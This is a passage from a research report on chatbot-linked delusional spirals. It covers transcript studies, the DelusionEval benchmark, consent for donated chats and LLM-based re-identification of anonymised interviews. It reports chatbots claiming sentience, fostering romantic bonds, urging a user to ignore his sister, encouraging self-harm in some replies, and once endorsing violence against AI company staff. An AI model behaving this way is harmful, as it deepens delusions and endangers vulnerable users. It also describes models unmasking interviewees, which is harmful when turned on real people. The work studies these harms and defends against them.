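Here "code" is 1 if the message shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the ratio between the expected remaining lengths. For romantic interest the ratio was more than 2, so conversations continued for over twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Harrison Dupré writes that claims of intimacy and sentience were "found to double user engagement", but the regression can't establish that, because a lonely user who has fallen in love may keep writing whatever the chatbot replies.

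The chatbot's replies to suicidal messages were inconsistent. It acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%.

Two figures circulate for how often chatbots encouraged violence. According to the summary accompanying the published paper, chatbots encouraged or enabled violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. These are the shares of the 82 violent user messages that were followed by each behaviour at least once in the next three messages. A sentence in the earlier preprint gives 17% for encouragement, but a figure caption in the same preprint agrees with the published summary, so the 17% is almost certainly the discouragement rate attached to the wrong behaviour.

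Even the correct figure, "a third", largely describes what happened to a few people, because only two users sent more than four violent messages each. One reply could also count more than once if a user sent several such messages in a row. The researchers confirmed only the users' messages by hand, and in the sample of 20, most of the model's flags for encouraging violence were wrong.

One reply is alarming enough that a company's chatbot should never write it, however common or rare such replies are. A user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn" them afterwards, do it with her beside him.

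### Missing comparisons and missing diagnoses

The study had no comparison group, so, as with Allan Brooks's conversation, nobody can tell how unusual its percentages are. The researchers warn that many of their codes describe behaviour that also occurs in harmless chats, and that their inventory can't separate delusional conversations from others. Researchers also need transcripts from ordinary users to make that comparison.

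The study also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes. A user who writes that he can travel faster than light may be psychotic, joking or writing a story, and the team revised its instructions many times to help the model recognise role-play. Only four users gave their age and sex (three men and a woman, aged between 30 and 55), so the study can't show which groups are most at risk.

A planned study could fill part of this gap. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. This could show whether changes in a patient's chats came before or after changes in their symptoms, but it would also combine two of the most sensitive kinds of records a person has.

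### Turning transcripts into tests of newer models

Donated transcripts describe models that companies may since have changed or withdrawn. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used such transcripts to test newer models. They selected 589 passages, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 users' transcripts. In each passage, the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours. Each tested model received the real conversation up to a user's message and wrote the next reply. A second language model then scored that reply, using the same method and cut-offs as before.

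For the next message, the test went back to the original transcript, so the new model's replies never influenced the rest of the conversation. The comparison was fair because every model was given the same text. But a model that had answered sensibly from the first day might never have reached the strange conversations in the test.

The table gives the share of replies with each type of behaviour:

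| Replies | Delusional | Romantic or similar bond | Encouraged or enabled harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

GPT-4o seems to have done better on the repeat test even though the model had not changed. It wrote most of the original replies, but the researchers had chosen these passages because the replies were bad, so a second attempt would usually turn out better. The repeat test also lacked ChatGPT's memory and system instructions. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with GPT-4o's 50.3% on the repeat test, not with the 86.2% for the original replies, and it still did much better.

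Newer and larger models weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model could also do well in one category and badly in another. The small model Qwen3.5-9B gave few delusional replies but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Longer conversations made replies worse. The share of replies to suicidal messages that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Safety tests that use a single question will miss this effect.

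The tests also used a programming interface instead of the apps that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two and reports that the same programming interface gave opposite results two months apart. A DelusionEval score therefore describes one version of a model on one date, and Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't make a chatbot clinically safe. OpenAI and Google, whose models were among those tested, helped fund the work.

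Other researchers can apply to use the passages under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). They must limit access to approved staff and must not share the text, try to identify anyone in it, or link it to other data in ways that make identification easier. They also may not use it for insurance, job screening or police profiling. If Stanford ends the agreement, they must normally destroy their copies. The agreement allows only non-commercial research, so a company testing a chatbot before selling it might not qualify.

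Eight researchers checked the released passages by hand for remaining personal details. They withheld the longer conversations because they couldn't reliably anonymize them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test that found the effect of long conversations, one of the project's most important results.

### What interviews add

Interviews can cover what happened between conversations, which transcripts don't record. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. According to the team's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants came from an online community of people with similar experiences.

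The people who reported harm had often started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or work on grand theories. Some came to think of the chatbot as an intellectual authority, and several believed it was alive. They described losing sleep and money, applying for patents, contacting strangers about their discoveries and dismissing their families' worries. One still didn't want to give chatbots up, saying "I'm too productive with them."

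Interview accounts suggest when to intervene, since a relative may notice missed sleep or a patent application long before seeing a transcript. They also depend on memory, and people who know the outcome tend to see warnings in earlier events. Researchers could check some of this against an export of the user's chat history, for example to date the first conversation that wasn't about work. The interviews and the transcripts may come from overlapping communities, so a theme that appears in both isn't necessarily confirmed independently.

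### Consent when the donor is or was ill

A person can understand a consent form and still be too ill to judge what donating will mean. Two of the 19 transcript donors had felt they needed to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. For someone in that state, sending transcripts to a university could be part of the delusion. If the bookkeeper had offered his chats in the sixth week, he might have hoped the researchers would confirm his code in the tax tables.

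A researcher can test whether donors understand the study by asking what they expect to happen to their transcripts. Someone who expects a prize or an investigation hasn't understood it. The researcher can then wait a month and ask again before anyone reads the text. Excluding everyone who is still ill would be simpler, but the collection would contain only transcripts from people who recovered, whose conversations may have been different.

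Donors also need to know about later uses. People who let a university team study their chats may not expect other researchers to download passages, or a team to send their words to several AI companies to test new models. A consent form should let donors accept or refuse analysis, quotation, testing and sharing separately. It should also explain that they can withdraw from future work but nobody can recall a passage already published.

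### Families and minors

One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, so somebody else must have supplied the end of that transcript. Relatives can have good reasons to share a transcript, such as wanting to prevent another death, but the person may have told the chatbot things because the family would never read them. Researchers should ask whether the person left any sign of their wishes, whether close relatives disagree, and whether the team could analyse the text without quoting it. They can also offer to accept the file unread, so that parents don't have to go through their child's last messages to donate them.

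When the donor is a minor, researchers usually ask for a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. A parent who exports the account may discover a secret relationship or pages of complaints about the parent, so the teenager should be able to refuse without giving a reason. Requiring a parent's permission will also exclude some teenagers who turned to a chatbot about abuse at home. If researchers keep the transcript, they should ask the donor for consent again at 18.

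### Whose consent is needed?

The question is sharper in research on online dating, where two people write a private exchange but only one of them donates it. McDonald, Parkhill and colleagues spent 12 months working with experts on trauma and sexual violence to build Ube, a platform through which daters can donate data about sexual consent.

Researchers have a good argument for accepting the donor's consent alone. If a message shows someone pressuring a date into sex, asking the sender for permission would let him block research into his own behaviour. It could also put the donor in danger by alerting him that she had kept the evidence. But the sender may have done nothing wrong, and may have written about his health or his past believing that only one person would read it. Reporting an encounter doesn't give the donor the right to publish everything the other person wrote.

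Donors have a stronger claim to share a chatbot transcript than a conversation with another person, because they are its only human author and the chatbot has no privacy to protect. But the people they mention also have a claim to privacy, and usually don't know that the conversation exists. Asking everyone named in 121,415 messages would be impossible, and it would reveal to many of them what the donor had written. A reasonable compromise is to let the donor consent to confidential analysis, remove details about other people before sharing anything, and ask those people before publishing a passage in which friends could recognise them. Some passages would have to be left out, including some of the most revealing ones.

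Donating messages can cause distress. Experts who reviewed Ube's design suggested mental health checks during donation, since rereading old messages can revive the original experience. The same precaution makes sense for someone who has to reopen chats from before a breakdown.

### Finding a crisis in the files

Researchers who collect these transcripts should expect to find threats of suicide or violence and decide in advance how they will respond. Most such messages will be months old, and the person may now be well. But a donor who uploads a suicidal conversation may assume that someone at the university will read it within a day, when in fact a computer will label it months later.

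The consent form should state how soon anyone will look at the transcripts, whether the team can offer help, and when it would tell a doctor, the police or a person under threat. Removing names before analysis protects donors, but it prevents an analyst who finds a threat from knowing whom to contact. A separate staff member could hold the list that links donors to files and open it only under written rules.

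### Donors in court or in the press

A donor who is suing the company has an interest in the study's results, as does a company that funds the study. Researchers can still accept the donor's transcript, because a complete export is equally useful whoever sends it. They should ask for an export of the whole account instead of a lawyer's selection, record that the donor is suing, and check whether the results change without that person's data. They should also advise donors to speak to their lawyers before taking part, because the company's lawyers may ask for what a donor told the researchers, and an offhand remark in an interview could contradict the donor's claims in the lawsuit.

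Press coverage can also make a donor identifiable. The Stanford team published a short description of each of its 19 users' experiences, and some of those users had already told their stories to journalists. If the bookkeeper's sister had told a newspaper about the hidden code in the tax tables, a description that mentioned the code would identify him and reveal whatever else it said about him. Researchers should search for existing coverage before they write a description, and show the donor the exact words they plan to print.

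## Collecting transcripts from ordinary users for comparison

Chatbots claimed or implied sentience to 18 of the 19 harmed users in the Stanford study. To find out whether that is unusual, researchers need to collect transcripts from ordinary users and label them the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has transcripts from 100 harmed users and 100 ordinary ones:

| | Chatbot claimed sentience | Chatbot never did |
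|---|---|---|
| Harmed users | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary users | 80 | 20 |

The figure of 90 out of 100 looks damning until we see that 80 out of 100 ordinary users had the same experience. The usual way to compare the two groups is the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (90 / 10) / (80 / 20) = 2.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The table can't show how likely a user is to come to harm, because the team decided how many harmed users to include. But if harm is rare, the odds ratio roughly equals how many times as common harm is among users who saw such claims as among those who didn't.

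The result also depends on who agrees to take part. If ordinary users with embarrassing chats were half as likely to donate as the others, the team would receive transcripts from 40 users who saw claims of sentience and 20 who didn't. The odds ratio would double to 4.5, even though the chatbots' behavior hadn't changed.

Human-like talk seems to be common in ordinary use. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed the chats of 300 regular users. They judged that ChatGPT presented itself as human-like in 47.1% of its messages and that users treated it that way in 22.5% of theirs. The Stanford team defined its categories differently, so we can't compare these percentages directly with its results for harmed users.

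A fair comparison also needs users who talked to the same models at about the same time. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied, with a marked increase after GPT-4o's release. Harmed users from 2025 would therefore look unusual next to ordinary users from 2023, even if their behaviour was typical for 2025.

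The comparison also depends on how much each person used the chatbot. If a chatbot claims sentience in one reply per 1,000, a user who receives 300 replies has a 26% chance of seeing such a claim, while one who receives 20,000 is almost certain to. Researchers can compare rates per message or choose ordinary users who chatted as much as those who reported harm. But if flattery harms people partly by keeping them in conversation, matching on the amount of use will hide some of the harm, so it makes sense to report the results both ways.

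### How a donation works

In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, which they can then share with researchers. Karnam and colleagues relied on this right to build their collection, InVivoGPT. About half of their donors lived in the United States, where the regulation generally doesn't apply, but OpenAI lets users there export their data too.

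A typical donation has seven steps:

1. The researchers explain what the file contains, who will read it and what could go wrong, and ask for consent.
2. The user requests the account export and waits for it.
3. A script on the user's own device removes names, email addresses and the account profile.
4. The user reviews what is left and deletes anything they don't want to share.
5. The user uploads the file to a server that only the research team can open.
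6. The team pays the user.
7. The team deletes the file on a stated date, or earlier if the donor withdraws.

The script in the third step will miss some identifying details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, ran such a script in each donor's browser but warn that no automatic method reliably removes mentions of workplaces, life events or other people. The fourth step gives donors more protection, but they may delete the passages that matter most to a study of harm. The software could record how many messages a donor removed without keeping their content, so that researchers would at least know how much is missing.

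Researchers often send donated text to an AI company for labelling. Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, noting that donors had already disclosed their chats to the same family of models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sent text to AI companies under terms that forbid the companies from training on it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a study of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. They summarised each conversation on their own server and gave GPT-4o only the summary to classify.

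### What recent studies collected

Two more collections handled donated chats differently after upload. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the chats to other records about the same people. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately made it impossible to connect a donor with a file.

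| Study | Donors | Who could take part | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | Users in the US and four EU countries with at least 100 conversations over 90 days | 138,231 ChatGPT conversations |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 | Active users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan | 202,590 ChatGPT conversations |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 767 | Weekly users in the US, UK and Canada | ChatGPT histories, and later work records from 425 of them |
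| Zhang and colleagues | 237 | American users of Character.AI | 4,664 chat sessions |
| Ammari and colleagues | 36 | Students at one American university | 1,631 ChatGPT conversations |

None of these is a random sample of chatbot users. Ammari and colleagues put up flyers on campus, and the other teams recruited through Prolific or Clickworker, websites that pay people to take part in studies and do small jobs. InVivoGPT leaves out light users, so it is better suited to comparison with harmed users who chatted for months. The four-country collection includes lighter users, with a median of 60 conversations each. Its donors are two-thirds men and have an average age of 29, so its results may not apply to, for example, a 60-year-old widow with a companion chatbot.

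Payments varied widely. Karnam and colleagues paid $5 for conversations and up to $12 in total, while Zhang and colleagues paid $20 for conversations plus $4 for a survey. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella set a rate in each country at or above the local minimum wage. The students received $10, plus $2 for each friend they referred, up to a total of $20. Referral payments recruit people quickly, but they bring in groups of friends who may use chatbots in similar ways.

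Sehgal and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, screened 4,600 people. Of the 2,884 who were eligible, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated their chat histories. Months later, the team invited the 767 to share their records of paid studies on Prolific, and 425 did. These 425 used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't share their records. This suggests that the second request didn't favor heavier or lighter users, but it doesn't show whether the 767 resembled the 2,117 eligible people who never donated a history.

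The linked records also showed that 68% of the 408 paid survey-takers with usable records had asked ChatGPT for help with a paid study at least once, though this affected only 1% of their submissions. A history donated by a paid survey-taker may therefore contain pasted survey questions. If a question is about feeling hopeless, a program that labels messages could mistake it for a statement about the user's own feelings.

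To link records, the team has to keep a code that connects each person to a file. Ammari and colleagues didn't keep one. They stored email addresses separately for payment and afterwards replaced them with a one-way hash. This protects students if someone steals the files, but it also prevents the team from finding and deleting a particular student's chats. The consent form disclosed this limit but also promised a right to withdraw at any time, although in practice students could withdraw only before uploading.

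A random code would avoid this problem. The donor would receive it at upload, and the team would store it with the file instead of a name. Anyone who later regretted donating could send in the code to have the file deleted. Some people will lose their codes, but that is better than making deletion impossible for everyone.

### Who donated in the Character.AI study

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. They asked participants about their well-being, their friends and relatives, and how they used the chatbots. All participants could then donate chats through a browser extension, and 237 of them (21%) did.

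Only 11.8% of participants said they used chatbots mainly for companionship, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". Because romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated sessions, it would be a poor sign of harm on this platform, even though most of the harmed users in the Stanford study had expressed romantic interest in a chatbot.

People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used chatbots intensely or confided in them a lot. Among users overall, more intense use went with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues note that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company, so the survey can't show that chatbots made anyone unhappy.

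Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could check how donors differed from people who refused. They used a regression that estimates the effect of each characteristic on the odds of donating while holding the others constant. Converting its coefficients gives these multipliers:

| Characteristic | Odds of donating multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Being single | 1.49 |
| Confiding more in chatbots (one point) | 1.46 |
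| Longer use of the platform (one step) | 1.28 |
| Higher well-being (one point) | 0.83 |
| More intense use (one point) | 0.57 |

A sentence in the study's supplement says that donors used chatbots more intensely, but the regression results show the opposite.

These differences could distort a comparison with harmed users in either direction. Happier people were less likely to donate, so donors may resemble harmed users more than typical users do, which would make a real difference between the groups look smaller. The most intense users were also less likely to donate. If they receive the most flattery, the donated chats will understate how common flattery is in ordinary use and make the harmed users' chats look more unusual than they are.

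Ordinary users may also have been harmed. Of the donated messages in which people confided most, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Researchers should ask comparison donors about their mental health before and after they started using chatbots, rather than assume that anyone who hasn't complained is well.

### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues tried to adjust for these differences with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They knew everyone's well-being but had chats only from donors, so they could study the link between chats and well-being only in the people who had chosen to donate. The method uses two equations. The first describes each person's tendency to donate:

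tendency to donate = γ₀ + γ₁ × time on the platform + γ₂ × age + … + u

A person donates if this tendency is above zero. The second equation describes well-being:

well-being = β₀ + β₁ × share of companionship chats + … + ε

The terms u and ε stand for everything the equations leave out. Distress that the survey didn't capture, for example, might make someone more willing to donate and also lower their well-being. An ordinary regression on donors could then give the wrong value for β₁. Heckman's method adds a term to account for this:

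expected well-being of a donor = β₀ + β₁ × share of companionship chats + … + ρσλ

λ = φ(c) / Φ(c)

c is the predicted tendency to donate, excluding u. Φ(c) is the probability of donating, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. ρ is the correlation between u and ε, and σ is the standard deviation of ε.

λ is higher when a donation is more surprising. If the first equation gave a donor an 80% chance of donating, λ is 0.35. If it gave them only a 10% chance, λ is about 1.75, because they probably had a strong reason to donate that the equation missed. If such reasons tend to go with low well-being, ρ is negative and the extra term accounts for their effect.

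The method assumes that u and ε together follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, which nobody can check for people who didn't donate. In practice it also needs at least one factor that affects whether people donate but has no direct effect on their well-being. Without one, λ depends on the same characteristics that appear in the well-being equation, and the method can separate its effect from theirs only by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve.

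The Character.AI study seems to lack such a factor. Its donation equation used time on the platform, gender, age and relationship status, all of which also appear in the well-being equation. It left out self-disclosure and intensity of use, two of the strongest predictors of donation. Donors also chose which conversations to share, and the correction can't account for the ones they held back.

After the correction, donors with a larger share of companionship chats still had lower well-being (coefficient −0.27, 95% confidence interval −0.46 to −0.09). This is believable mainly because two measures from the full survey, which didn't depend on donation, gave results in the same direction.

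A future study could create the missing factor by varying the payment at random. After everyone had completed the well-being survey, the researchers could offer half of them $10 for their chats and the other half $30. If more people donated for $30, the size of the offer would be a factor that affected who took part but was assigned only by chance.

### What makes people willing to donate

People's answers about sharing depend heavily on what researchers ask them to share. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive. Each participant also rated 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose, the type of conversation and the safeguards.

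Only the safeguards had a detectable effect. On a 100-point scale of appropriateness, scenarios scored about 4 points lower if nobody had told the user about the data collection, 2 lower if identifying details remained and 1 lower if the data wasn't anonymised. It made no detectable difference whether the data went to a university researcher or an insurance company, so a university may not be able to rely on its good name to reassure transcript donors. The safeguards' effects were also small. Even a scenario in which a hospital asked for consent and applied every safeguard would score only about 41, below the neutral point of 50.

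A Swiss experiment seems to point the other way. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had people ask a chatbot about upcoming votes, then invited them to donate the conversation to help train a public AI model. Of 205 people, 91.7% agreed. One group saw a label explaining how the project would handle their data, another could set conditions on its use, a third got both and a fourth got neither. Agreement ranged from 90.0% to 93.3% across the four groups.

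The donation was simulated, though participants didn't know this when they decided. They were asked to donate only a few questions about ballot proposals that they had asked a chatbot in a study. The analysis left out 86 people who didn't finish or failed an attention check. Even if all of them had refused, about 65% of those who started would have agreed, compared with 21% in the Character.AI study and 27% in the Pennsylvania one. Those studies asked for real private conversations and required more work, and we can't tell which of these differences discouraged more people.

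The Swiss results give a good reason to offer donors choices. Of the 102 people who could set conditions, 67.6% allowed only academic research and 59.8% wanted the data deleted once it had served its purpose. A single "I agree" button would have recorded their consent but not these limits.

### Public collections and their skew

Researchers who can't afford to recruit donors often use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from a separate website that offered access to OpenAI's models and told users their chats would be shared. Users who know their chats will be shared may avoid the subjects that matter most for documenting harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella add that such collections attract technically minded users.

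WildChat is very large but shallow. Karnam and colleagues counted about 2.6 million users in a recent version, of whom nearly 95% had only one conversation. Just 837 users met the standard for InVivoGPT of at least 100 conversations over 90 days. The researchers compared 300 of these heavy users with their own donors:

| Average | WildChat heavy users | InVivoGPT donors |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
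| Time from start to end of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

WildChat can help show how often a model flatters someone in a short exchange. It is a poor comparison for a delusion that grew over several weeks, because it contains few long conversations and doesn't record whether any user came to harm. ShareGPT, another public collection, is limited to conversations that users chose to share. According to the privacy norms study, it was withdrawn because it included social security numbers and other identifying details.

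### A "share with researchers" button

A button inside the chatbot could replace most of the donation procedure. The user would choose a study, see exactly what it would receive, remove anything private and send the rest. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed a signed download that would provide part of this, but the user would still have to find a study and upload the file.

None of the teams described here had such a button. The ChatGPT studies relied on OpenAI's export, and Zhang and colleagues had to write their own browser extension for Character.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published large studies of how people use their chatbots, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the companies release only summary statistics, which outsiders can't re-analyse.

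A button might help most by giving researchers a better sample. A company could show it to one user in 10,000, chosen at random, and report how many accepted. It could also publish the average age, hours of use and model versions of those who accepted and those who declined, without revealing anyone's chats. Researchers would know much more about who was missing from the sample than they do with volunteers from a paid survey site. An outside body should choose the users or check the selection, since the company has an interest in which conversations researchers see.

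## Removing identities and choosing how to share

Researchers who collect transcripts must decide how much of them to share. Readers want enough detail to check the findings, but the details that make a transcript convincing often help identify its donor, who doesn't want to be recognised by employers or neighbours. *Re-identification*, or working out who a de-identified record is about, has become much easier now that language models can search the web.

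### Four levels of de-identification

Suppose the bookkeeper sent the chatbot this message in his fifth week:

> It's ten past four and I still haven't slept. I've kept the books at Harlow Boats in Port Aldry for six years. We're the last yard in the county building wooden lifeboats, and nobody here has spotted the code in the 2019 tax tables. My sister Ruth wants me to see Dr Lamb. You told me to stop listening to her, so I have. On Thursday I'm reading the code out at the harbour meeting.

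A research team can de-identify it at four levels, each going further than the last:

| Level | The message afterwards | Evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete account details | Unchanged, but the file no longer holds his name, email address or account number | The link to his hospital letter and to the company-held logs |
| 2. Mask names and places | "I've kept the books at [COMPANY] in [PLACE] for six years. We're the last yard in the county building wooden lifeboats… My sister [PERSON 1] wants me to see [PERSON 2]…" | Names that would let a checker confirm his job or find his doctor |
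| 3. Generalise facts | "It's about 4 a.m. and I still haven't slept. I've done office work at a small manufacturer for several years, and nobody here has spotted the code in a government document. A relative wants me to see a doctor. You told me to stop listening to them, so I have. This week I'm announcing it at a public event." | The connection between his job and his delusion, and a meeting that witnesses could confirm |
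| 4. Rewrite the text | "I've been up all night with my discovery. My family wants me to get medical help, but I'm ignoring them, as you suggested. I'm about to tell everyone." | His own words, the hour, and whether the chatbot gave an order or a suggestion |

After masking, the message contains no names but still describes only one person. Each remaining detail reduces the number of people it could fit:

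people who fit = population × share with the first detail × share of those with the second × …

If the county has 500,000 residents, one in 250 is a bookkeeper, and one bookkeeper in 500 works for a boatbuilder, only about four people fit that description. Only one yard builds wooden lifeboats, so that detail probably narrows the four to one. Ordinary facts can also identify someone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that postcode, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans.

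Generalising the facts would stop most strangers from finding him, but anyone who attended the harbour meeting might still recognise the story, even after a full rewrite.

Careful changes can preserve some of the evidence. Replacing calendar dates with day numbers ("day 31, 04:10") hides when events took place but keeps their order and signs of lost sleep, which an assessor needs to judge cause. Replacing names with numbered placeholders lets readers see that the same sister appears in messages 40 and 900. The team should change the chatbot's words least, because changing "told me" to "suggested" makes the chatbot's part in the harm look smaller. But the team also needs to check its replies for identifying details, since they may repeat the user's job, town and family names.

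### How well masking holds up

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some details. Three research teams then tested whether language models with web search could identify the participants.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched six of the 24 interviews with scientists that seemed to mention published work to specific publications. Some of these were single-author theses, which left no doubt about who was speaking. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 33 interviews with scientists and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists correctly. It probably misidentified two others and gave no name for the remaining 22.

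In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts. The three totals shouldn't be added together, because the teams studied the same collection and may have found some of the same people. Nobody has confirmed the matches with the participants.

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they knew, so they had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. A company that blocks requests to identify people in its own chatbot therefore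 can't stop someone from using a downloaded model instead.

Wen and Li then applied standard masking software to 143 of the interviews. At least one of 12 set-ups still identified the subject in 122 (85.3%). Masking lowered the set-ups' average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%.

Masking failed to protect people in 85% of the 143 interviews, but Wen and Li chose only interviews that at least one set-up had already identified. These people were already easy to find, so the figure doesn't apply to masked chatbot transcripts in general. All the subjects had also described themselves on Reddit and linked to public web pages. The set-ups confidently and correctly named the professors among them 51% of the time on average, but the actors only 6%. Most bookkeepers have published nothing about their work, so they may be harder to identify than professors.

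Other differences make harmed chatbot users easier to identify. The subject of a typical AgentDoxx interview says about 800 words, while Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million. A lawsuit, a news story or a relative's post can give an ordinary person a public record they would otherwise lack. The risk grows with time, since a newspaper profile published next year may match a transcript that matches nothing today. These tests also don't cover the risk that a former colleague will recognise a story without software.

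A wrong match can also do harm. If a model attributes the bookkeeper's message to a different bookkeeper, that man may have to convince his employer that he never had a manic episode.

Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured participants in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. A person could reasonably take that as a promise of anonymity. A safer consent form would ask donors whether they would still agree if readers identified them.

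### What remains about a person's health

A reader who recognises someone from a single line can connect everything else in the transcript to that person. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader could learn from one conversation. They gave a language model 240 profiles from an American health survey and had it play each person in a chat with another model. In a separate step, the second model read only the chat and tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and depression severity.

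On average, its first guesses recovered about seven of the 21 facts in a profile (33%). It was right 93.5% of the time when it guessed marital status and 64.8% of the time when it guessed occupation. Nearly every chat revealed something about mental health, as expected given that this was the subject. These results show that masking gives little protection to someone a reader already suspects of being the author, although inferring these facts is not the same as finding the person.

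Zaman and Hoque used a model to rate the privacy risk of donated ChatGPT conversations. It rated 3.62% of them (6,532 conversations) as high or extreme risk because they included details such as a stigmatised condition or the name of a hospital. The conversations had already been through masking software, so either the software missed many names and locations or the model sometimes mistook a placeholder for a real name. The researchers checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with 94%, but they don't report how many ratings were based on placeholders.

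Saved memories need separate attention because they can put several facts about a person into one sentence. An example from Zaman and Hoque, with its details changed, includes a farmer's age, work and treatment for severe depression. They report health information in 41% of 7,051 memory entries, but they also gave 82% of the entries a score meant for text with no health information, so the true share is unclear. A team that shares transcripts should normally leave out the memory entries.

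### Rewriting as a defence

Because masking leaves so much behind, researchers have tested stronger treatments. Wen and Li tried several on their 143 interviews:

| Treatment | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Removing phrases that a specially trained model judged risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing facts with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

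False details worked best on average, but they are risky in a study of harm. Replacing one town with another is usually harmless, but replacing lithium with an antibiotic would hide that the user had stopped treatment for bipolar disorder. Anyone who uses this method should change only facts that don't affect the conclusion and tell readers that some details are invented. Telling the model used to identify people to protect privacy reduced its success rate further, to 21.6%, but a person trying to expose someone would leave that instruction out.

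*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more selective system called AURA. It first looks for details that could identify the speaker, including unusual ones that a standard list would miss. It then writes several replacements for those passages and leaves the rest of the text alone. It picks the version that reveals the least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that keeps the most useful content.

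The anonymisation method AURA was tested on 53 of Anthropic's interviews whose speakers an earlier search had apparently identified. Three models tried to identify the speakers again. They succeeded on 26 to 40 interviews after ordinary masking, depending on the model, and on none to seven after the strongest versions of AURA. Asking a language model to anonymise the text was much less reliable than AURA. A short request left 11 to 18 speakers identifiable, and a detailed request that also listed what to preserve left 23 to 33.

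The main drawback was the loss of context. Li and colleagues checked how many facts a reader could still connect to the speaker's background, such as a nurse's reason for distrusting AI summaries. The versions of AURA that combined a standard list of risky details with an individual one kept 72% to 76% of these connections, while masking kept 95.6%. The same versions kept 96% to 98% of the facts about what people said that didn't depend on their background. AURA therefore suits a study of which themes come up in conversations better than a judgement about what made one person ill, which requires knowing that person's age, medical history and circumstances.

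Rewriting can also change a passage's meaning. In a separate check, human raters judged 86.9% of 122 rewritten passages faithful to the original. An unfaithful rewrite would be a serious problem if the passage were the chatbot's reply to a suicidal user. A second person should compare every rewrite with the original before publication.

AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and a better model might identify people these three missed. Tianshi Li worked on both AURA and AgentDoxx, so a test by an independent team would be valuable.

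### When shared links became public

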